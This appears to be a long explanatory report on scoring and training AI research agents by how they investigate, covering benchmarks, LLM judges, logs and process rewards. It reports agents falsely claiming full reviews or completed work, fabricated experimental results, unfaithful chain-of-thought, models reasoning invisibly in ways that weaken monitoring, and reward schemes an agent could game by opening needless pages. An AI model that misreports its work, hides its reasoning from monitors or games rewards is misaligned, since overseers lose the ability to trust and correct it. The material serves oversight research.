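*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) grades only the choice of experiments, based on the results they produce. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs it and reports the results, so programming skill doesn't count. Each of the eight open-ended AI research tasks has a limit of 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

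The score compares the computing time an expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This method needs no theory of what good research looks like, and it gives credit to agents that work in unfamiliar ways. In the transcripts, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and would have lost marks on most checklists for good science, yet it scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it agreed to do, about the level of the best experts (the interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81).

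Skipping the repeats may have done little harm because the tasks have quick tests with little random variation, as Jaffe and Sherburn intended. Frontier research rarely has such tests. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores.

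They also tried to make an agent think more by requiring Claude Opus 5.0 to write at least 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It began to predict results in advance, list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment, and read more widely, all of which would raise a process score. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

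### Graded by people who had done the work

Most open research questions have no automatic test, and even expert opinion on the finished paper can be unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose graders who, like Penadés with his superbugs, already knew the question well. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written them to grade the results.

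One question was whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into traits that developers can adjust separately. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use. The first paper scored 2 (reject) on a scale from 1 to 6, and the second scored 1 (strong reject).

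The agents had done much that a process score might reward. They reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. They also reported negative findings honestly and repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism. According to the logs, one agent went wrong by settling on a method after five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. The other went wrong by rejecting all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, on the basis of small tests, and it spent most of its remaining time documenting that nothing worked. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second agent's paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap".

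The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But it listed them among dozens of minor points, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A process score that counted how often the agents sought criticism would have been high, so a better score would check what they changed in response.

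Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the first two had spent less than half of theirs.

The study covered only two questions. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Because both papers failed, the study can't show whether a process score would separate good papers from bad ones. It does show that a trace can give an early warning, since anyone reading the first agent's log could have seen on the first day that it had dropped most of its planned exploration, and could have told it to go back.

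### A checklist for the non-compete question

The manager's question is far narrower than these research projects, so an overseer can say in advance what a good investigation would include. The checklist below gives up to two points for each item, with one for a partial effort.

| Item | What earns two points |
|---|---|
| Sources consulted | The agent opened the rule and every document its answer relies on |
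| Currency checked | It noted how recent its copy of the Code was, then searched the Federal Register for later changes |
| Contrary evidence sought | It looked for court rulings against the rule, and for appeals against any ruling it found |
| Conflicts resolved | It explained which source prevails and why |
| Reason for stopping | It stated what it had not checked and why another search wasn't worth the cost, given the stakes |

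Four agents might score as follows. The first also confirmed that the FTC dropped its appeal against the Texas order. Without that check, it would lose a point.

| | Code, Register and courts | Code and Register only | Florida snippet only | One copy of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources consulted | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Currency checked | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrary evidence sought | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
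| Conflicts resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reason for stopping | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **0** | **1** |
| Is the rule in force? | No (right) | Yes (wrong) | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |

The second agent gets zero out of two for resolving conflicts because it never found the one that mattered. Giving it full marks for having no unresolved conflicts would repeat the problem with LongCat-2.0's feedback score. Under a simple rule, an agent that finds no conflict would get the two points only if it got full marks for seeking contrary evidence.

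The second agent earned a respectable total of 6 even though it gave the manager the wrong answer. Adding up the points treats the items as interchangeable, but the right answer here depends almost entirely on searching for court rulings. Multiplying the points, as in *TRACE*'s general approach, would give the second agent zero, but it would also give zero to the agent that opened nothing. It is probably better to report the five marks separately and set minimums that depend on the stakes. An employer about to rewrite a thousand contracts should insist on full marks for contrary evidence. A curious student could accept the second agent's answer, as long as the agent said it had not checked court rulings.

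The third item has to mention court rulings, because if it said only "looked for contrary evidence", a grader could reasonably give the second agent full marks for its search for a repeal. A law librarian could write the list once and use it for thousands of other regulations. Writing a reusable list is much harder for questions like the one about chatbot personalities, where even the experts had no agreed procedure.

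The checklist also needs testing on individual answers, a comparison missing from *MiroEval*. An overseer could give one agent several hundred questions about regulations whose status is known, have someone score the traces without seeing the correct answers, and compare how often the agent was right after high-scoring and low-scoring investigations. If it were right 90% of the time after a good investigation and 60% after a poor one, about 15 answers of each kind would be enough for the gap to equal two standard errors. With rates of 80% and 75%, it would take about 560 of each.

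## Can the record of an investigation and its judge be trusted?

Scoring a trace against a checklist works only if the judge notices bad research and the trace shows what the agent did and why. A judge may miss a fault that the trace clearly shows, and even a perfect judge may be unable to tell from the trace that an agent's stated reason for stopping wasn't the real one.

### Do LLM judges notice planted faults?

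*Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale University and IBM, tested judges on planted faults. The researchers took traces and reports from research agents and had a language model add one fault to each, leaving everything else unchanged. Two people with graduate training in language processing checked that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. The originals may have had other flaws, but those appeared in both versions.

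This produced 472 pairs, of which 140 had a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. The 17 kinds of fault included repeating the same search and citing a source that doesn't support the claim. Fourteen language models then scored the two versions of each pair separately. A judge passed if it gave the original a strictly higher score. These are the pass rates for six of them, including the best in each column:

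| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7%** | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | **54.5%** | **47.5%** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The chance level for these figures is below 50% because ties count as failures. A judge that gave every trace the same score would pass no pairs, which is probably close to what Qwen3-32B did with reasoning. The judges scored reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and a judge that picked those scores at random would pass about 45% of pairs. So a pass rate of 45.7% could come from a judge that detected nearly half of the faults and gave tied scores to the rest, or from one that scored at random. In either case, the faulty trace scored at least as well as the sound one more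 than half the time.

The planted fault closest to the non-compete example is "shallow reflection", in which an agent sums up what it has found without noticing what is missing, roughly as the careless agent did when it read the Code and stopped. GPT-OSS-120B passed 57.5% of the 40 pairs with this fault, GPT-5.4 passed 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge of claims that the agent's sources didn't support, passing 51.9% of those pairs. GPT-5.4 passed ten of the 11 pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but 11 pairs are too few to show that such faults are easy to spot.

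### Grading one step at a time

The researchers also had four of the judges grade a single step, given only the steps before it. The table compares this with grading whole reasoning traces, with and without a rubric:

| Judge | Whole trace, no rubric | Whole trace, rubric | Single step, no rubric | Single step, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
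| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 25.7% | 20.0% |

Grading single steps raised every judge's pass rate by 19 to 34 points. On traces, the rubric clearly helped only GPT-5.4, and only when it graded the whole trace. The rubric made the two small models worse at grading steps. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that a rubric turns one decision into several harder ones, each requiring evidence from all over a long trace.

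Rubrics worked better on reports, where they raised the pass rate of all four judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, from 23.2% to 56.9%, when it graded one passage at a time. Some of that gain may come from the averaging itself, since an average of several marks produces fewer ties than a single overall mark.

The step-by-step results also somewhat overstate the judges' ability, because the test shows the judge the altered step directly. An overseer who doesn't know where the fault is must have every step graded. If a judge wrongly objected to 2% of sound steps, a trace of 100 sound steps would produce two false alarms on average. The judges were also better at noticing shallow reflection when they had the whole trace, though they were better at noticing repeated searches when they saw one step.

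Developers often run an agent several times and keep the run that a judge scores highest. When judges had to pick the original over four to seven faulty versions at once, they succeeded less often than when they compared it with only one, and the drop was largest for traces. The drop is partly due to the larger number of comparisons. A judge with an independent 55% chance of choosing the original in each of five comparisons would put it first only 5% of the time.

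Real carelessness may be easier to notice than these planted faults, because each fault was a single small edit written to read smoothly, while a careless agent usually cuts corners at several steps. All the judges date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. An overseer can test any judge the same way, for example by deleting the search for court rulings from a good trace on the non-compete question and checking whether the score falls.

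### Do human experts agree with each other?

Developers usually check LLM judges against human graders, who often disagree with each other. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank reports on computer science questions, three at a time, and split the rankings into 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair, and they agreed on which report was better, or that the two were tied, 55.0% of the time. The LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

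Hwang and colleagues add that the experts' agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one of them called a tie. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit for those pairs could give 82.9%, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

Other tests report more agreement between experts, such as 68.4% in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and 79% in *DEER* (2025). *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) gives 69.8%, but its developers kept only the totals and can no longer reconstruct the figure. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because agreement depends on how ties count and on how much the reports differ in quality. Hwang and colleagues found much more agreement when they compared three clearly unequal systems instead of six.

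The LLM judge did not agree more often with experts who knew the topic better. Its overall score agreed with the expert's on 66.7% of 60 pairs when questions were in or near the expert's field, and on 58.7% of 75 pairs when experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The experts also valued different things. One cared most about relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citations. Adding more graders would not remove that kind of disagreement.

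Narrower questions produce more consistent grades. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim. The two people who checked the planted faults in *Time to REFLECT* had an agreement score of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they knew which fault to look for and saw the altered words highlighted. Graders are therefore more likely to agree on whether an agent looked for court rulings than on whether it investigated well.

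Averaging over many reports also helps. In *LifeSearch* (2026), people and an automatic rubric ranked seven systems on 30 tasks, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the judge and the experts when ranking systems, but only 0.25 for individual reports. Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones, so a judge that never detects a missing search for court rulings will still favour agents that skip that search to save time.

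### What the program records and what the agent writes

When an agent searches, the program that runs the search tool can record the query and the results. The agent doesn't write that record, but it does write its reasoning and its report, including anything the report says about how it did the research. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, make a similar distinction in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They separate an agent's actions from its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

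A log of actions is useful only if it is complete and the agent can't edit it. The log can miss work that the agent hands to other agents, because the program may store their records separately.

### Claims about work that the agent didn't do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' claims about their own work against logs. The researchers gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and asked them to describe what their review had covered. All the files fitted within each model's memory limit. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

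Of 1,140 runs, only 366 opened every file. In the other 774, the agents described their work as follows:

| What the agent said about the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

Four in five incomplete reviews came with a misleading account, though the models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it didn't mention the gap in 54.

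Agents that falsely claimed a full review also did worse work. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and these agents missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A manager who read only the final report would have had no warning of this.

These were coding agents with a fixed list of files. Web research has no such list, so nobody can calculate what share of the relevant pages an agent opened. But the same method can check any specific claim an agent makes about its work, such as "I searched for court decisions and found none".

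Agents' admissions of partial work or failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, compared their final reports with the logs and the feedback they had received. This record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. In one, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was validated and that every citation resolved, although feedback one round earlier had found no matching citations. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure, but with so few reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be above 10%.

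Some false claims look more like hasty conclusions than inventions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69% of the false claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A research agent that had checked only the Code and the Federal Register could likewise overstate its work by writing that it had verified the non-compete rule, and the log would show both checks.

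Agents that run scientific experiments have similar problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also notes that nearly all the evidence on unreliable agent reports comes from expert review or a single LLM judge, which again raises the question of whether the judge is reliable. Smyth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having a program count the files the agent opened. They use an LLM judge only to classify what the agent claimed and to check which defects it reported.

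### Does written reasoning show what decided the answer?

A log can show that an agent stopped after reading the Code, but not why. The agent's written reasoning may give an explanation, which researchers call faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Early experiments found that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. As *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended on every step the model wrote.

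Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Each argument may look reasonable on its own, but something the model didn't mention is probably pushing it towards "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

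Reasoning can also mislead by omission. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. Suppose the personnel manager mentions that the company's lawyer thinks the non-compete rule is in force. The agent opens the Code, agrees with the lawyer and explains its answer by quoting the effective date. Everything it writes is accurate, but it may have stopped looking because of the lawyer's opinion. Neither the log nor the reasoning would show whether it did. An overseer could find out by asking the same question several times with and without the remark, then comparing how often the agent goes on to search for court rulings.

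That test needs several runs, so it is better suited to evaluating an agent before release than to checking one report. Training that rewards an agent for reasoning that looks good can also make its written reasoning less honest.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Reasoning text can help an overseer even when it is imperfect. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning "can be far more effective" than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

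A year later, the prospects for relying on written reasoning are worse. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, Taylor and colleagues report that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, they find that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

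OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Later training by reward could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

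draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction and calls on all the leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, the loss of visible reasoning is partly a side effect of making models better, which developers are unlikely to stop doing.

Many overseers outside the AI companies can't see an agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked providers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic offered several display settings, and some of its models showed no reasoning by default. A firm that relies on such a summary is grading the agent on a description of its reasoning.

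All this matters less for an agent's searching and reading than for its thinking. A model may be able to solve a mathematics problem without writing anything, but to search a court database it has to call a tool, and the program can log the call. An agent may still answer from memory, as some of the untraceable claims in *MiroEval* suggest, but then the log shows that it didn't look the answer up.

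### What can logs settle?

The checklist for the non-compete question had five items. A complete log can settle part of each:

| Item | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources consulted | Which pages the agent opened and what text came back | Whether its answer relied on them |
| Currency checked | Whether it searched the Federal Register, and for which dates | Whether it noticed how recent its copy of the Code was |
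| Contrary evidence sought | Whether it searched for court rulings and appeals, and what it found | Whether it gave the results any weight |
| Conflicts resolved | Whether it saw both the Code and the Texas order | Why it followed the order |
| Reason for stopping | How many searches it ran and what the last ones returned | Why it stopped |

The third column doesn't always require trusting the agent. If the agent writes that the Texas order overrides the Code, a lawyer can check the argument, which is equally sound whether or not it persuaded the agent. An overseer can also estimate whether another search would have been worth running, whatever reason the agent gave for stopping. To find out whether the answer relied on the Texas order, the overseer can run the agent again with the order removed from its search results.

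For other parts of an investigation, a reader has to rely much more on the agent's own account. The agent may have noticed a reason for doubt and left it out, or dismissed a source for a reason it didn't state. It may also have decided on its answer before it began to search and ignored whatever it found. Repeated tests can show how often an agent does these things in general, but not whether it did them in the report the manager is reading.

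A manager can check the agent's account of its own work if the program that runs the tools attaches a list of every search and opened page to the report. If the agent claims in the report that it checked for court rulings but the list contains no such search, the manager can see the problem without reading the trace or asking a judge.

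## What happens when agents are trained on how they investigate?

A developer who can score an agent's investigations can also train the agent to score higher. The agent then learns whatever raises the score, which may be better research or behavior that only looks like better research.

Most developers use reinforcement learning to train agents on how they investigate. A model attempts a task many times, and the training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version of each based on GRPO, a method that many developers of search agents now use. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times, then takes the reward for each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.

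Suppose an agent tries the non-compete question eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Outcome supervision applies each attempt's number to everything the agent wrote in it. If one of the right attempts relied on the Florida snippet, training reinforces that shortcut as strongly as the search that found the Texas order. It also discourages a sensible check of the Federal Register if the attempt ended in a wrong answer. Process supervision can treat these steps differently only if someone can score them.

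### The early case for rewarding steps

In 2022, Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, gave two main arguments for process supervision. The first was that data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to get for long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy decades from now. The second was that a sufficiently capable system will eventually find ways to make the outcome measure look good without doing what its developers wanted.

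Ought's example was a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer lists the studies, checks whether the participants resembled that person, drops the weak studies and summarizes the rest. Ought expected only a good process of this kind to produce right answers. But it conceded that training on results had usually worked better in machine learning, where systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in vision and language. One reader replied that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for results instead.

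Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. Models trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and models that imitated human-written solutions got 14.8% wrong. The larger difference was in the reasoning behind right answers. Human checkers found a mistake in the reasoning for 12.4% of right answers from the model trained on final answers, compared with 3.8% for one trained on human judgments of each step. The checkers often disagreed, and counting only mistakes that both checkers saw lowers the figures to 2.1% and 0.5%.

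Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, which predicts how good a solution is, using only right and wrong final answers. Its scores matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched those final answers. Taking a model that had learned to imitate human solutions and training it further against this reward model gave the lowest rate of faulty reasoning, 3.4%. So a model can learn something about good steps from outcomes, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Research can differ, because an agent that skips the search for court rulings will still be right about most regulations.

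The best-known evidence for process supervision is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the study compared two reward models for picking one of them. One was trained on final answers and the other on 800,000 human labels of individual steps. The step-trained model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps with a 95% chance each would score 60%. Its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more recent science and mathematics exams it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

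The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data. Step labels still gave clearly better results. OpenAI wrote in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. The experiments were also limited because the model that wrote the solutions never trained against the reward model, so it had no chance to learn what would fool it.

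### The success of outcome rewards

Developers have since done very well with plain outcome rewards. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason at length mainly from rewards for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) cite this work in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* as a sign that step labels may matter less than people had thought, and prove a theorem that supports the idea.

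Their learner has a fixed set of *n* recorded attempts, each with *H* steps, and knows only the total reward for each attempt. It looks for step rewards that add up to those totals as closely as possible. It can then use the estimated step rewards to predict the average reward of some new way of behaving. With high probability, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *n*)

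|*R*| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new behaviour. For each action in each situation, divide how often the new behaviour takes it by how often the recorded attempts did. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

Surprisingly, this *C* is enough. Suppose each attempt has 20 steps with two options per step, and the recorded attempts chose at random. A new agent that always takes the first option makes each choice twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so *C* is 2. But its whole sequence of choices would appear only once in about a million recorded attempts. A simpler analysis of outcome supervision would put that million into the bound, but Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals needs only the 2, just as learning from step rewards does. Outcome supervision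 is therefore no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in *H*. Those factors can be large, because *n* must grow with *H*³ to keep the bound the same, and *H*³ is a million for a 100-step investigation. Real learners may need far less data than the bound allows for.

The theorem is less reassuring for research agents. In the example, *C* is small because the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. A research agent's situation includes everything it has read, so two attempts with different histories are never in the same situation. Jia and colleagues point out that in the usual word-by-word treatment of language models, *C* essentially becomes the ratio for whole attempts, which brings back the figure of a million.

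The theorem also assumes that the data already exist. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must explore to get their data. It presents an efficient method for many problems, but also a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

Most importantly for diligence, the theorem defines the value of a step as its contribution to the total reward. If the lucky Florida snippet earns full marks, opening nothing else was a good step by that definition. The theorem doesn't help an overseer who wants the agent to find the Texas order for its own sake.

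Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into safe step rewards. The developer can reward each step by how much it raises the expected result above what a reference agent would typically achieve from that point. The best behaviour under these rewards is also the best under outcome supervision. Rewarding each step with the expected result itself can go wrong. For example, if an agent with a 90% chance of being right received 0.9 for every step, it would increase its total reward by never finishing.

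### Rewards for single searches

Some developers of search agents reward each step for the information it adds. *CIGPO* (2026) measures this with a separate, frozen copy of a language model. If *p*ₜ is the probability that this model gives to the right answer after the agent's *t*-th reading step, the reward for that step is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₜ₋₁

Suppose the frozen model initially gives "no" a 50% chance on the non-compete question. The agent reads the Code, and the effective date lowers the chance to 20%. The agent then finds the Texas order, which raises the chance to 95%. The first step earns −0.92 and the second +1.56, for a total of 0.64. An agent that went straight to the Texas order would also earn 0.64, so the total is fair, but the training penalizes the first agent for reading the rule that the manager asked about. The method also needs the right answer in advance.

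In theory, this reward is hard to inflate, because the agent gets no reward for a page that adds nothing. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared a similar method, IGPO, with a plain outcome reward and two other process methods, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO. GiGPO compares actions taken from similar points in different attempts, and Tree-GRPO splits an attempt into branches and compares them. The table shows the average percentage of right answers on five sets of questions. Hermes and XML are formats in which the model can write its searches.

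| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The outcome reward performed best in three of the five settings. IGPO nearly matched it in one setting and collapsed in another. Zhao and colleagues suspect that IGPO collapsed because the untuned model's probabilities were too poor to guide it.

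The same study found that outcome rewards can reinforce answers that the agent's searches could not have supported. The standard copy of Wikipedia used for this training lacked the documents needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agent trained on outcomes still got 1,697 of these right at least once, probably from memory. On 831 of them, every attempt was right, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. On the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, training rewarded the agent for unsupported answers. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points, more than the choice of reward did.

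### Rewards for supported citations

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for supporting its answer. Their training questions are puzzles that require finding several unnamed people, places or things in turn. A language model splits each puzzle into single facts. The agent gets credit for a fact if its final response names every person, place or thing in that fact, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts links it to the answer. The last condition stops the agent from getting credit for true but irrelevant facts.

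A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for the share of facts supported, relative to the best attempt in the group. The average scores below are for the larger of two models on four sets of hard search questions, with either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens of text available to the agent.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 29.3 | 37.6 |
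| Outcome reward only | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Partial credit for wrong answers | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Citation credit for right answers | 38.2 | 43.0 |

All the reinforcement learning used the 64,000-token limit. With a 128,000-token limit, the agent trained only on outcomes did no better than it had before that training, while the one trained on citations gained almost five points. Outcome rewards may have taught the first agent shortcuts that suited the shorter limit.

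These results look much better for process rewards than Zhao and colleagues' did. The questions were harder, and the reward checked specific facts instead of estimating each search's value. Zhang and colleagues were also testing their own method, whereas Zhao and colleagues were comparing other people's. Listing the facts to check took almost no extra work because a program had built the puzzles from known links, but real questions rarely come with such a list.

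### Ranking whole investigations

When no answer key exists, a developer can still ask which of two investigations is better. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turns such comparisons into a reward. The agent attempts a task 16 times, and an LLM judge compares the attempts in a knockout tournament, reading both the steps and the final answers. The best attempt earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the others fall in between.

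After each match, the judge also identifies the steps that decided it. Those steps get up to double weight in training, with more weight for steps that won later rounds against stronger opponents. The judge writes down strategies that worked, and the system stores them. On later tasks, it gives the agent the three most suitable strategies, and it drops those that repeatedly fail to help.

The agent, built on the small Qwen3-8B model, won 69.1% of comparisons with baseline research reports. An agent trained with an earlier version of the tournament, without the step credit or the stored strategies, won 54.7%. On DeepResearch Bench, where a Gemini model did the grading, ArenaFlow scored 43.2, the earlier version 37.6, and Perplexity's commercial research agent 42.3.

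It is unclear how much of this came from rewarding good steps. The only test that removed each part separately was on travel planning, where removing the reward for good steps lowered the score from 55.4 to 48.6, but removing the stored strategies lowered it to 41.2. Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and one of the two judges in the baseline comparisons, so those comparisons may have favoured an agent trained on its judgements.

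Three human annotators checked the judge's choice of decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The match was fairly good, at 79.5 out of 100. But the judge identifies decisive steps only in the winning attempt, so it may credit whatever the winner happened to do, much as Baron and Hershey's students did with successful doctors.

### Ten needless pages

Process rewards become dangerous when an agent can earn them without doing the work. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.05 for each source the agent opens. An agent that has a probability *s* of being right and opens *n* sources expects to earn

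*s* + 0.05*n*

Opening ten needless pages adds 0.5 points to an agent's expected score, as much as raising its chance of being right from 40% to 90%. On the non-compete question, an agent that opens the Code and the Texas order and has a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 1.05. An agent that opens a copy of the Code and 19 irrelevant pages and has a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 1.10, so training would favour it.

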